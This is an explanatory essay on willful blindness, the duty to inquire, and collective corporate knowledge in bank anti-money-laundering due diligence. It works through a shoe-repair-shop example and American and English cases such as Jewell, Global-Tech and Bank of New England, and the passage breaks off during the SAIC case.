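# Willful blindness and the duty to inquire in bank customer due diligence

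## What banks must find out about their customers, and what it means to know

Customer due diligence (CDD) is the work a bank does to find out who its customers are and whether the money in their accounts makes sense. Under the legal doctrine of willful blindness, someone who suspects that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it can face the same liability as someone who knew. Both matter whenever a bank handles money that might come from crime.

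The owner of a shoe-repair shop in an American town deposits about $2,000 in cash each week for a year, much as other repair shops nearby do. Then he starts depositing $9,000 twice a week, all in twenties held together with rubber bands. At $30 a repair, he would need 600 customers a week to earn that much, but the teller walks past the shop every morning and rarely sees anyone in it. She chats with him as she counts the cash, and over six months she accepts $468,000 without ever asking where it comes from.

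The money may be legitimate if, for example, the owner is selling his late father's watch collection. But he might also be depositing a drug dealer's cash along with his own takings.

### Why dirty money needs a bank

Money laundering means processing the proceeds of crime so that they look legal. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is the US Treasury bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), the main American statute against money laundering. FinCEN's *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* describes three steps. In placement, the launderer gets the money into the financial system. In layering, he moves it around until the trail is hard to follow. In integration, he brings it back through further transactions that make it look clean. If the shoe repairer is laundering, his deposits are the placement. Wiring the money through a string of companies abroad would be layering,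 and buying an apartment with what comes back would be integration.

Large amounts of cash are heavy and easy to steal, and few people selling an apartment will accept them. Once the money is in an account, it can cross a border in seconds, and the bank's own records begin to make it look legitimate. Placement, the step of getting the cash into the financial system, is also when the launderer is most exposed, according to the *Introduction* to the manual for bank examiners published by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which coordinates the American agencies that supervise banks. Bank staff can see the cash when it is deposited, while an investigator who looks later sees only transfers between accounts.

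A shop makes good cover because it can mix criminal cash with its real takings. ICAS's *AML Awareness* (2019), a guide from the Scottish institute of chartered accountants, notes that the method works best in a business with few costs that rise with sales, such as a car wash or a tanning studio. Shoe repair is fairly close to that, since a cobbler needs few materials beyond glue and heels. If a grocer falsely claimed nine times last year's sales, his suppliers' invoices would show that he hadn't bought enough groceries.

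Money laundering does not require a corrupt banker. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing* (2026), a set of guidelines from an international body of bank supervisors, starts from the premise that criminals may use banks with or without the bank's intention. A teller can help a launderer just by counting the notes.

### What a bank has to find out

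In CDD, the bank identifies the customer, learns what the account is for, and then checks the account's activity against what it learned. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision describes what the bank learns as a customer profile, which includes details such as the purpose of the relationship and the usual size of transactions. For the shoe repairer, it might read "one shop, local trade, about $2,000 a week in cash". If $18,000 a week comes in instead, the bank can see from the profile that this is nine times what it expected.

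A red flag is a feature that calls for an explanation. The FFIEC's *Appendix F*, a long list of red flags for examiners and banks, includes several that could almost describe this shop: a sudden change in a business's cash pattern, deposits far out of line with those of similar shops in the area, and sums just under a reporting threshold. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and he brings $9,000. Splitting up cash to stay below the threshold is called structuring, and it is a federal offence even if the money was earned legally. A red flag gives the bank a reason to ask questions, but the FFIEC warns that it is not by itself evidence of crime. In the FFIEC's *Cash-Intensive Businesses*, examiners start from the premise that most such businesses are legitimate.

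When the risk is higher, the bank must carry out enhanced due diligence (EDD), which means asking more questions, getting better evidence and often obtaining a senior manager's approval. EDD typically applies to foreign politicians and to customers who keep a large balance and regularly wire money abroad.

Much of this work involves establishing a customer's source of funds and source of wealth. Source of funds means where the money in a particular transaction or account came from, such as last week's takings or the sale of a watch. Source of wealth means how the customer acquired everything they own, which for the shoe repairer might be through thirty years of work and an inheritance.

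If an account belongs to a company, the bank must also identify the company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, because the name on the paperwork may be someone else's, such as a cousin's. The US government had planned to collect owners' names in a database of its own, but it has mostly abandoned that plan. A rule of August 2026 permanently exempts domestic companies from reporting their owners to FinCEN, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). Banks had hoped to use the database for their own checks, Sanneh (2026) reports in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*, but they still depend heavily on asking the customer. According to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), a FinCEN proposal of November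 2026 would make permanent an existing relief that spares banks from identifying a company's owners again at every new account, while stating expressly that banks may seek more information about them.

If the answers don't remove the doubt, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to the authorities. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) against Bank of America, American banks must generally do so within 30 days for transactions of $5,000 or more that the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" are suspicious. A transaction is suspicious, for example, if it is of a sort the customer would not normally make and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts. The bank must look into the transaction, but it does not have to work out whether a crime happened.

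### From knowledge to negligence

A crime generally consists of a forbidden act together with a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*, as Foster (2021) explains in *Mens Rea*, a guide for the US Congress. States of mind come in grades. In every row of the table below, the teller takes the cash and asks the owner nothing.

| State of mind | What it means | The teller |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The person knows the fact. | The owner has told her that the extra cash is a drug dealer's, and she believes him. |
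| Willful blindness | The person suspects that the fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. | She thinks it is probably drug money. A colleague who lives above the shop starts to tell her what goes on there, and she cuts him off so that she can say she never knew. |
| Reckless disregard | The person goes ahead despite a serious and obvious risk, without necessarily taking steps to stay ignorant. | She sees a serious risk that the money is criminal, but the queue is long. She would have listened to the colleague. |
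| Suspicion | The person thinks there is a real possibility that the fact is true. | It crosses her mind that the cash could be criminal, though she thinks an honest explanation more likely. |
| Reason to suspect | The person has information that would make a reasonable person in the same job suspicious. | She has noticed the bundles, the sums and the empty shop, and has thought nothing of them. |
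| Negligence | The person should have known of the risk and did not. | She never opened the account history, as her job requires, so she has no idea that the deposits have jumped. |

The difference between willful blindness and reckless disregard is narrow, and a good deal of litigation depends on the distinction. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished them in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent case that has become the standard American reference. A willfully blind defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning it, while a reckless defendant merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk. A teller who interrupts her colleague to avoid learning about a suspicious deposit is therefore in a worse position than one who is distracted by the queue, even though the same money goes into the same account.

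Suspicion requires much less. *CPS updated money laundering guidance*, by the law firm Howard Kennedy, treats *R v Da Silva* (2006) as a leading English case on the meaning of the word. The Court of Appeal required only that the person think there is a more than fanciful possibility that the facts exist. A vague unease is not enough, but a teller can suspect the shoe repairer while thinking he is probably innocent.

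Every standard down to suspicion depends on what the teller actually thought, but reason to suspect does not. An incurious teller who honestly noticed nothing odd could not be willfully blind, yet she could easily have had reason to suspect. MyLawyer's *The secondary money laundering offences*, a British legal guide, points out that "reasonable grounds" require enough information to go beyond speculation that somebody might be laundering money. The fact that shoe-repair shops are useful to launderers would not be enough, but this shop's deposits probably would be.

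Reason to suspect and negligence overlap, and lawyers do not always distinguish them. When the British Parliament debated an offence based on "reasonable grounds" in 2002, the Attorney General called it the negligence offence. A person with reason to suspect already has facts that should raise suspicion but draws no conclusion from them, whereas negligence can also mean never collecting those facts.

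The case as first told does not settle which row the teller belongs in, because her silence is consistent with all six. To find that she was willfully blind, a court would need evidence of what she believed and why she did not ask.

### Liability for the crime and liability for not asking

The teller's silence can lead to legal trouble in two separate ways. British law distinguishes them more clearly than American law does, so this example assumes the shop is in Leeds.

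Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank teller, like anyone else, faces up to 14 years in prison if she takes part in an arrangement that she knows or suspects helps another person keep or use criminal property. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Money Laundering Offences*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, prosecutors must prove that the money came from crime. They need not identify which crime, provided the circumstances leave no other explanation. They must also prove that the teller had the required knowledge or suspicion. She has a defence if she reports her concern and gets consent before handling the money.

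Suspicion is enough for this British offence, so a willfully blind teller in Leeds is covered without any special doctrine because she already suspects. In the United States, the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986 imposes criminal liability on people and institutions that knowingly assist in laundering, so a teller who avoided finding out could argue that she never knew. American courts use the doctrine of willful blindness to treat her deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

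The other mechanism is the duty to inquire, a legal obligation to ask questions and test the answers. The law punishes the failure itself. A British bank employee who has reasonable grounds to suspect laundering, and can help identify the launderer or find the money, faces up to five years in prison for failing to report it. Since June 2021 the Crown Prosecution Service has allowed its prosecutors to bring that charge even when they cannot prove that laundering took place. Breaking the due diligence regulations carries up to two years in prison, and the prosecutor need only show that the business did not comply. This is close to what the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* calls strict liability, where the offender's state of mind is irrelevant, but a business has a defence if it took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence.

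Suppose the police investigate and find that the watches were real and the owner sold them one at a time to collectors who paid cash. There was no criminal property, so nobody laundered anything, whatever the teller believed. The bank may still have broken its duty to inquire, because for six months nobody compared the deposits with the profile or asked about them. Suppose instead that the cash was a drug dealer's, but the bank asked about it in the first week. The owner produced forged receipts good enough to fool a careful banker, and the bank checked them and kept copies. The teller and the bank may then both be innocent, even though drug money went through the account.

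Both mechanisms use the same vocabulary, which often causes confusion. FinCEN imposes civil penalties for "willful" breaches of the BSA, and in the Bank of America order it states that reckless disregard or willful blindness is enough to make a breach willful. The government need not show that the bank knew it was breaking the law. In such a case the bank disregards its own obligations, for example by ignoring a gap in the system that monitors accounts. A finding of willfulness therefore does not mean that a customer committed a crime or that the bank knew of one.

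Willful blindness could not replace the duty to inquire, because it applies only to people who already believe that something is probably wrong. A bank that collected no information about its customers would seldom form that belief. Its tellers would have no profile to compare with the shoe repairer's $18,000 a week, and could truthfully say that the amount had never seemed odd to them.

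## How the law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge

The leading American case on willful blindness is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jewell had driven a car across the Mexican border with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat. The statute punished people who "knowingly" imported or possessed the drug, and Jewell testified that he had not known it was there.

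Jewell and a friend had met a stranger in a Tijuana bar who gave his name only as Ray. Ray offered to sell them marijuana and, when they declined, offered $100 for driving a car to Los Angeles. The friend, who testified that "it didn't sound right to me," turned the job down, but Jewell took it. According to a drug agent, Jewell later admitted thinking there was probably something illegal in the car. He had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, found nothing, and assumed that the border officers would find nothing either. He had noticed a void in the trunk but did not investigate it.

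The jury could have decided that Jewell was lying and had known about the marijuana all along, or it could have believed him and concluded that he did not know for certain only because he had taken care not to find out. The trial judge told the jurors they could convict him even in the second case, provided his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid the truth. They convicted him, and the appeals court upheld the verdict by nine votes to four.

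Judge James Browning, writing for the majority, reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge. He added that people say they "know" things they are not certain of, so someone who is aware that a fact is highly probable can act knowingly. He also worried that drug traffickers would exploit a rule that counted only certainty as knowledge. Many couriers could then testify truthfully that they had no positive knowledge of their load, and a jury could convict them only by wrongly disbelieving them or by disregarding the law.

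The phrase "high probability" comes from section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under that section, a person counts as knowing a fact if he realises that it is highly probable, unless he honestly believes the opposite. The section applies only to existing facts, such as what is in a trunk, and not to the future results of conduct. It also doesn't require the person to have avoided learning the truth, so a courier who is nearly sure he is carrying drugs meets the definition whether or not he refuses to look.

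Anthony Kennedy, then an appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, wrote for the four dissenters. He accepted the code's definition but objected that the trial judge had not given it to Jewell's jury. The instruction did not require Jewell to have been aware of a high probability that the drug was in the car. Kennedy pointed out that a child on holiday in Mexico might decide to carry home a gift-wrapped package from his mother without learning what was inside, and nobody would think him guilty. The instruction also left out the exception for honest belief, so jurors might have convicted Jewell because a sensible man would have searched the car more carefully. Finally, it allowed them to convict someone who was "not actually aware" of the drug, although Kennedy read the code as defining knowledge, not as providing a substitute for it.

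Kennedy thought a properly instructed jury could have convicted Jewell on the same evidence. Browning conceded in a footnote that the judge should have put the first two points to the jury more directly. The Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *Deliberate Ignorance*, includes both. Jurors must find that the defendant was aware of a high probability that there were drugs and deliberately avoided learning the truth. They may not convict someone who actually believed there were no drugs, or who was just careless or foolish.

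### Belief and avoidance

The Supreme Court addressed willful blindness in *Global-Tech*, a 2011 patent case. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* describes the decision as the first in which the Court held that willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge, potentially in every federal criminal case that requires proof of knowledge.

Pentalpha, a Hong Kong appliance maker, had agreed to supply an American company with deep fryers. It copied everything except the cosmetic features of a successful fryer by the French firm SEB, using a sample bought in Hong Kong, where SEB's fryers carried no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any American patents, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's. He failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a reassuring letter. In the opinion, which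 FindLaw reproduces, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that he could see no motive for withholding this from the lawyer except to prepare a claim of plausible deniability.

The Court's test has two parts: the defendant must personally believe that the fact is highly probable, and must act deliberately to avoid learning it. The lower court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk" that SEB held a patent. Alito rejected both parts of that formula, because a known risk may be improbable, and a person can be indifferent without doing anything to stay ignorant.

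Willful blindness therefore differs from recklessness in two respects. A reckless Pentalpha would have thought that there might be a patent and started selling without checking. On the view of the facts most favourable to the verdict, the actual Pentalpha thought a patent highly likely and had its lawyer search without telling him the one fact that would have led him to it. Neither the code nor the Court puts a number on "high probability", so jurors must decide for themselves how sure a defendant must have been. Alito gave a rough idea by borrowing from Glanville Williams, a Welsh scholar of criminal law, who thought a court should find willful blindness only where "it can almost be said that the defendant actually knew".

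Williams also wanted a third element. In his account, which Browning quoted in *Jewell*, the person avoids final confirmation because he wants to be able to deny knowledge later. Not all American courts have kept this element. The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Heredia* (2007) that prosecutors do not have to prove that a defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defence. A driver might leave a suspicious trunk closed because she is afraid of the people who loaded it. The trial judge may tell the jury that such a fear would mean she had not acted deliberately, but does not have to.

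### When failing to ask is enough

Most people who handle someone else's dirty money keep quiet and do nothing as elaborate as misleading a lawyer. Judge Richard Posner considered whether keeping quiet is enough for willful blindness in the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Giovannetti* (1990), an appeal from Illinois.

Nicholas Janis, a gambler, owned a small house outside Chicago and rented it to a bookmaker he knew, who supposedly wanted it for a friend who had just divorced. The bookmaker's gambling ring used the house as a "wireroom" to take bets by telephone, and an aide to the head of the ring often paid the rent. Prosecutors pointed out that the house was a short way down a side street from the road Janis took to work, so he could easily have driven by to check on it. Judge Posner answered that not driving by showed only a lack of curiosity. Janis would have been avoiding the truth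 if the house had been on the main road and he had changed his route for fear of what he would see.

The trial judge had given an ostrich instruction, which tells jurors that they may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Posner thought the strongest criticism of such instructions was that they tempt juries to convict people who were merely negligent. He believed a judge should not give one when the only question is whether the defendant knew or was completely innocent. The court sent Janis's case back for a new trial.

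Posner did allow for purely mental avoidance, which he described as "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will". This seems hard for a prosecutor to prove. Twenty-five years later, in the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Roberto Macias* (2015), Posner admitted having written the phrase and said it sounded like a judge playing psychologist.

Macias had moved money from the United States to Mexico for a drug cartel. He had once smuggled migrants, and he testified that he assumed this money came from migrant smuggling too. A jury convicted him of joining a drug conspiracy, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years. The appeals court reversed the conspiracy conviction because there was no evidence that he had done anything to avoid finding out. If someone had offered to tell him what the cartel smuggled and he had answered "I don't want to know", he would have been willfully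 blind. But his job was to move the money, and he had no need or duty to learn how the cartel had earned it.

Posner then added a qualification that is important for banks. He wrote that a failure to ask questions is sometimes "a ducking of responsibility, a violation of duty", and may then be equivalent to taking evasive action.

The Seventh Circuit relied on that idea in August 2026. Law.co's *United States v. Carrie Musselman* (2026) recounts that Musselman was a chiropractor whose clinic treated chronic pain with a small electrical device that staff stuck to the patient's ear. It fell off after about a week. The clinic billed Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, under a code for devices that surgeons implant. Each ear device cost the clinic $500 or less, and Medicare paid about $6,500 for it. Six employees separately raised concerns. One nurse sent Musselman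 an article warning that sales representatives' advice on billing codes was mostly false. Musselman responded by asking the manufacturer, who referred her to a consultant working for his company. The consultant told her that the code was correct.

The court rejected Musselman's argument that someone who makes inquiries cannot be burying her head in the sand. Taking steps that obviously won't produce real answers does not protect a defendant, and Musselman could have called Medicare or a billing expert with no stake in the device. As the owner of the business, she also had a heightened obligation to look into red flags, so the jury could count her failure to ask obvious questions against her. The court upheld her fraud convictions and 20-month sentence.

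A bank employee whose job is to question unexplained cash is more like Musselman than Macias. If she is nearly sure that the money is dirty and says nothing, a court that follows these cases could treat her silence as avoidance. This is somewhat at odds with *Global-Tech*, where the Supreme Court faulted the lower court for not requiring active efforts to avoid knowing. The Seventh Circuit addresses this by treating silence in breach of a duty as equivalent to an action. It admits that the line between avoidance and indifference is thin, and the trial judge in Musselman's case had thought the ostrich instruction a close call.

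### Sixty thousand dollars in a grocery bag

The main American money-laundering offence, 18 U.S.C. 1956, carries up to 20 years in prison. One common form requires a financial transaction that actually involves the proceeds of a crime listed in the statute. The defendant must also know that the money comes from some form of unlawful activity and that the transaction's purpose, at least in part, is to conceal something about the money, such as its source or owner.

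Ellen Campbell was an estate agent in North Carolina. In the summer of 1989 she spent about five weeks showing houses to Mark Lawing, a drug dealer who told her he owned a car-customising business. He and a friend turned up in Porsches during working hours, often with beer, and he once showed her a briefcase containing $20,000 in cash. He agreed to pay $182,500 for a lakeside house. When he could not get a loan, he proposed that the contract state a price of $122,500 and that he secretly pay the sellers the other $60,000. He brought the cash to the agency's office in small bundles in a brown paper grocery bag, and tipped Campbell a couple of hundred dollars.

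Lawing's explanation was that his parents were going to take out the mortgage and would qualify only at the lower price. He said they must not find out about the $60,000 because he had persuaded them to help by telling them the house was a bargain.

A jury convicted Campbell of money laundering, but the trial judge set the verdict aside and acquitted her. In *United States v. Campbell* (1992), the Fourth Circuit reversed the acquittal. It accepted that Campbell had wanted only to close the sale and collect her commission, but found her motive irrelevant because the statute required her to know Lawing's purpose, not to share it. The government had to prove that she knew both that the money was criminal and why Lawing was hiding it, but the secret $60,000 payment was so irregular that a jury could readily infer the second from the first.

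The appeals court described the evidence that Campbell had deliberately closed her eyes as "not overwhelming". It included the Porsches, the cash and the long absences from work, though the trial judge had noted that plenty of law-abiding people around the lake lived similarly. Campbell's colleague also testified that before the sale Campbell had said the funds "may have been drug money", but the colleague had told the grand jury that she remembered no such remark. The appeals court held that a reasonable jury could find on this evidence that Campbell had deliberately closed her eyes. But it also upheld the trial judge's order for a new trial, because a judge deciding whether to order one may weigh the credibility of witnesses.

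The case would be harder for prosecutors under *Global-Tech*, which came 19 years later. "May have been drug money" could mean that Campbell thought it highly probable, or only that she had considered the possibility. It is also not obvious what she did to avoid learning more. She heard an odd story and did not check it, which is roughly what Janis did with his tenant. A prosecutor today would probably want the kind of evidence Posner described, such as Campbell stopping a colleague who had begun to tell her about Lawing.

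The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* describes an easier case, that of the lawyer Stanley Stern. Stern let a group of swindlers pass money through his law firm's escrow account, turned much of it into cash for them, and took a commission. He never asked where the money came from, and he told an FBI agent that he had thought it was drug money. It was actually the savings of a Florida businessman they had defrauded. Stern still received five years in prison, because the statute requires only that the defendant know the money came from some form of crime. For the same reason, Posner was puzzled that prosecutors had not charged Macias with money laundering. Macias said he had thought he was moving the profits of smuggling people, and Posner thought a laundering case would have been easy to win.

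### The blind eye in English law

English lawyers call deliberate ignorance "blind-eye knowledge", after Admiral Nelson, who is supposed to have put his telescope to his blind eye at Copenhagen to avoid seeing a signal to withdraw. Suspicion is enough for the main British laundering offences, so the idea matters more in other areas of law. The best-known modern authority concerns marine insurance.

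In 1990 a fire in the engine-room workshop of the *Star Sea* damaged her beyond economic repair. Litigation Letter's *‘Blind Eye’ Knowledge* explains that, under the Marine Insurance Act 1906, the insurer does not have to pay for a loss due to unseaworthiness if the ship went to sea in that condition "with the privity of the assured", which broadly means that the owner knew of it. The insurers refused to pay, and the dispute reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001). The insurers failed to prove blind-eye knowledge. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Good faith and the ‘blind eye’*, they had to show that the owner suspected or believed that the ship was unseaworthy and had deliberately decided not to investigate.

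The English requirement of suspicion is closer to belief in a high probability than it sounds, because Lord Scott of Foscote required the suspicion to be firmly grounded and aimed at specific facts. A shipowner with a vague feeling that his fleet could be in better order does not have blind-eye knowledge of a particular ship's defects. The other half of the English test is easier to meet than its American counterpart, since a decision not to look is enough and the owner need not go out of his way to avoid the facts. The argument that Janis could have driven past his house would have been stronger in an English court, though prosecutors would still have had to show that he stayed away because he suspected what was there.

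### Is looking away as bad as knowing?

Courts usually justify the doctrine by saying that the willfully blind are as culpable as those who know. This is easy to believe in Pentalpha's case. Someone who misleads his own lawyer seems no better than someone who knows about a patent and ignores it, and may be worse, since he has also planned how to get away with it.

In other cases, it is less clear that deliberate ignorance is as bad as knowledge. Suppose two tellers at the shoe repairer's bank each think the cash is probably drug money, and each cuts off a colleague who starts to explain. The first would have kept taking the deposits whatever she heard, and only wants to be able to tell the police she didn't know. The second would have reported the owner at once, but she likes him and can't face it. In *Contrived Ignorance* (1999), the legal philosopher David Luban calls people like the first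 teller foxes and people like the second ostriches, and argues that their blame depends on what they would have done had they known. The first teller is about as guilty as if she had known. The second also behaved badly, but she never chose to help a drug dealer in the way a knowing accomplice does.

Alexander Sarch, another legal philosopher, defends the doctrine within limits in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019). He regards it as a legal fiction under which courts treat people as knowing what they do not know. He argues that the fiction is fair when someone has failed so badly in a duty to inform himself that he is as culpable as if he had known. It is unfair to people with milder failings or better reasons, so Sarch thinks the present doctrine is only partly justified. The frightened driver in the Ninth Circuit illustrates the difficulty because the law there lets the trial judge decide whether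 the jury hears that her fear might excuse her.

Even if the moral claim were always true, it would not settle what a statute means. In *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (1994), Douglas Husak and Craig Callender object that the willfully ignorant do not know, and that convicting them under a statute that requires knowledge offends the principle of legality, under which courts may punish only what the law has forbidden. Kennedy, the only dissenter in *Global-Tech*, made the same objection. He also doubted the moral claim. He thought it was not obvious whether a defence lawyer who avoids learning that his client is lying on the witness stand is as bad as one who knowingly arranges the lie, and that legislators should decide.

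Browning replied in *Jewell* that the objection is circular. If "knowingly" covers awareness of a high probability, courts are not stretching the word. This reply is persuasive up to a point, but it fits the Model Penal Code better than it fits *Global-Tech*. Under the code, being nearly sure is a kind of knowing, whether or not the person also looked away. A court that also requires deliberate avoidance seems to be describing a different state of mind and deciding that it is just as bad.

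Kennedy would instead have let juries infer knowledge from the avoidance itself, since people seldom work hard to avoid confirming something they do not already believe. The result would usually be the same, except when the jury believes a defendant who says he never found out, which is the case that worried Browning.

For money laundering, the objection is weaker. *Willful Blindness* (1993), a note in the *Washington University Law Quarterly*, traces how Congress passed over bills that would have covered people who had "reason to know" that money was criminal, or who acted in "reckless disregard" of it, before settling on "knowing". A Justice Department official had warned that "reason to know" might catch people who were only negligent. In its report on the legislation, the Senate committee then stated that "knowing" should include willful blindness, as the Department of Justice pointed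 out in Stern's case. Judges who apply the doctrine to section 1956 are thus doing what at least the committee expected. The 1993 note still urged Congress to write willful blindness into the statute, because the doctrine leaves business people unsure how far they must investigate their customers.

NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, made a more practical complaint in a brief in *United States v. Farrell*. It argued that using the doctrine without a proper factual basis lowers the government's burden of proof. The worry is much the same as Posner's, that a juror who hears about shutting one's eyes may start to ask what the defendant ought to have seen.

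### The person who never suspects

No version of the doctrine, American or English, covers someone who never becomes suspicious. Kennedy wrote in *Jewell* that true ignorance, "no matter how unreasonable", cannot make a person guilty of a crime that requires knowledge. In *Macias*, Posner gave the example of a stranger who asks for help carrying a box across the street. If the box contains cocaine and the helper has no idea, he has assisted a drug dealer but committed no crime. Campbell, too, would have been innocent of laundering if she had sincerely believed the story about Lawing's parents, however foolish the belief.

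An employee who avoids learning more once she is nearly sure that something is wrong risks prison, but a business that deliberately keeps her from becoming that suspicious may escape the willful blindness doctrine altogether. Because the doctrine depends on what a person suspects, gullible people are useful to launderers, who would rather deal with an agent who believes any story than with one who suspects the truth and plays along. Suppose a bank gives one employee the cash, another the customer's file and a third the wire transfers, and none of them ever talks to the others. Each may honestly see nothing strange. Whether the bank itself could then count as knowing what its employees know between them is a separate question.

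The American doctrine also excludes people with modest suspicions. A teller who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the cash is criminal may be reckless to accept it, but she does not believe this is highly probable, and section 1956 does not punish recklessness. Sarch would narrow the gap by treating repeated indifference to the truth as knowledge in some cases. That would still exclude an employee who has seen nothing suspicious, and only the duty to inquire can cover her.

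## How a bank as an organisation can know something

Prosecutors can charge a bank in its own name, but a bank has no mind and can't itself know or suspect anything, so courts have to work out what it knew from what its employees knew. They usually start from the rule that a company knows whatever any one employee learns in the course of the job. That rule doesn't settle cases where one employee takes the cash, another keeps the customer's file and a third sends the wires, because each may know only facts that look harmless on their own.

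### Thirty-one withdrawals

Judge Bownes (1987) gave the best-known American answer in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*, writing for the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. The case concerned James McDonough, who visited the bank's Prudential branch several times a month to withdraw large amounts of cash from corporate accounts. He asked the teller for counter checks, blank checks that the teller encodes with the customer's account number. He made out two to four of them to cash, each for $5,000 to $9,000, and handed them over together. The teller recorded each check separately but gave him all the cash at once.

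On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, the bank paid out more than $10,000 in cash. It should have reported each withdrawal to the government within 15 days, but it reported none until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

Employees had noticed that the withdrawals were odd. They speculated that McDonough was a bookmaker and suspected he was splitting the money between checks to avoid the reports. An internal memo later concluded that whoever managed the branch "would have to have known that something strange was going on."

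Prosecutors charged the bank, McDonough and two former head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy. The trial judge directed an acquittal on a conspiracy charge, and the jury convicted the bank on all 31 remaining counts. Neither McDonough nor the tellers were convicted. The government did not have to prove that McDonough was a bookmaker or that there was anything wrong with his money, because the bank's crime was failing to report.

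The bank argued on appeal that the rules hadn't given it fair warning, because every check was for less than $10,000. Bownes replied that the regulations defined a transaction as a physical transfer of currency from one person to another, and McDonough had received the cash all at once each time. The bank also argued that a pattern of failures was one felony, with a maximum fine of $500,000. Bownes counted 31 felonies, although the bank was fined far less than the maximum for that many.

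It was harder to decide whether the bank had broken the law "willfully". The trial judge told jurors that this meant acting with a specific intent to disobey the law, "with a bad purpose". She then explained how a bank could have such a state of mind.

The government had to prove that the bank knew about the reporting requirement. The judge instructed jurors that they could find this if any one employee knew about the requirement, or if several employees each knew part of it and together knew all of it, which lawyers call collective knowledge. For example, one teller might know that cash withdrawals above $10,000 had to be reported, and another that several checks presented together counted as one withdrawal. Under this instruction, the bank would know that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable even though neither teller did.

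The government also had to prove intent. Jurors could find intent if one employee had willfully failed to file a report. They could also find it if the bank as an organisation had consciously avoided learning about and observing the reporting requirement, provided the failures resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". The judge told them to consider what the bank had done to teach its employees the law and check their compliance, and how it had responded to relevant information.

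The bank complained that these instructions invited jurors to convict it for poor internal communications, which would be mere negligence. Bownes disagreed. He reasoned that large companies divide knowledge among their employees when they divide the work, so a company's knowledge of an operation is the sum of what the employees running it know. Otherwise a company could plead innocence because no single employee had seen enough to understand what was happening. Since the Bank of New England divided its work this way, he considered the collective knowledge instruction "not only proper but necessary".

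### Why not asking was enough

Bownes upheld the instruction on organisational indifference by relying on Supreme Court decisions about regulatory statutes. In those decisions, the Court had accepted that a person who disregards a statute and is indifferent to its requirements acts willfully.

Plenty of evidence showed that the bank had the information it needed. In May 1983, when the charged withdrawals began, a project coordinator told all branch managers and head tellers in a memo that they had to report multiple transactions totalling more than $10,000 in a day. The branch manual and the back of the reporting form contained similar instructions, and an auditor had discussed the matter with Orlandella and Murphy.

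The staff therefore had instructions covering withdrawals like McDonough's, and they suspected him of trying to avoid the reports. Bownes held that, in those circumstances, jurors could find flagrant indifference in the failure "to, at least, inquire" whether the withdrawals were reportable. An employee could have settled the matter by asking the bank's auditor. The failure to ask mattered because the employees were already suspicious and the bank had a legal duty to report. Judge Posner reasoned similarly in *Macias* when he later remarked that silence can be "a violation of duty".

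On August 7, 1984, law-enforcement officers told the branch manager and head teller that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable. The bank still had eight days to report his latest withdrawal on time, but it didn't. The trial judge let the jury consider this failure as evidence of the bank's attitude during the earlier months.

The acquittals are harder to explain. A former teller, Simona Wong, testified that Murphy knew the withdrawals were reportable and had once decided not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". If the jurors believed Wong, they had good evidence that at least one employee acted willfully, so Murphy's acquittal is odd, although she faced a separate charge of aiding and abetting. They may instead have doubted Wong and convicted the bank for its indifference as an organisation. Jurors don't give reasons, so we can't be sure. The appeals court only had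 to decide whether the evidence, taken in the light most favourable to the government, was sufficient to convict.

### The case against adding up knowledge

Critics object that collective knowledge can make a company guilty even when each of its employees is innocent. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation*, Judge Tatel (2010) accepted a version of this objection for the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

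Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on possible rules for recycling contaminated materials from nuclear sites. SAIC had promised to avoid conflicts of interest and to disclose any that arose. Meanwhile, it was working for companies involved in a recycling project in Tennessee, and one of its vice presidents sat on the board of a trade association that lobbied for recycling standards. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which allows it to recover triple damages from someone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment.

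The trial judge told jurors to imagine everything that SAIC's employees knew as "one collective pool of information" and decide whether it gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims. The jury found against SAIC, and the court ordered the company to pay about $6.5 million. Tatel agreed that the evidence was enough for a jury to find SAIC liable, but because of this instruction he set aside the False Claims Act verdict and sent the case back for a new trial.

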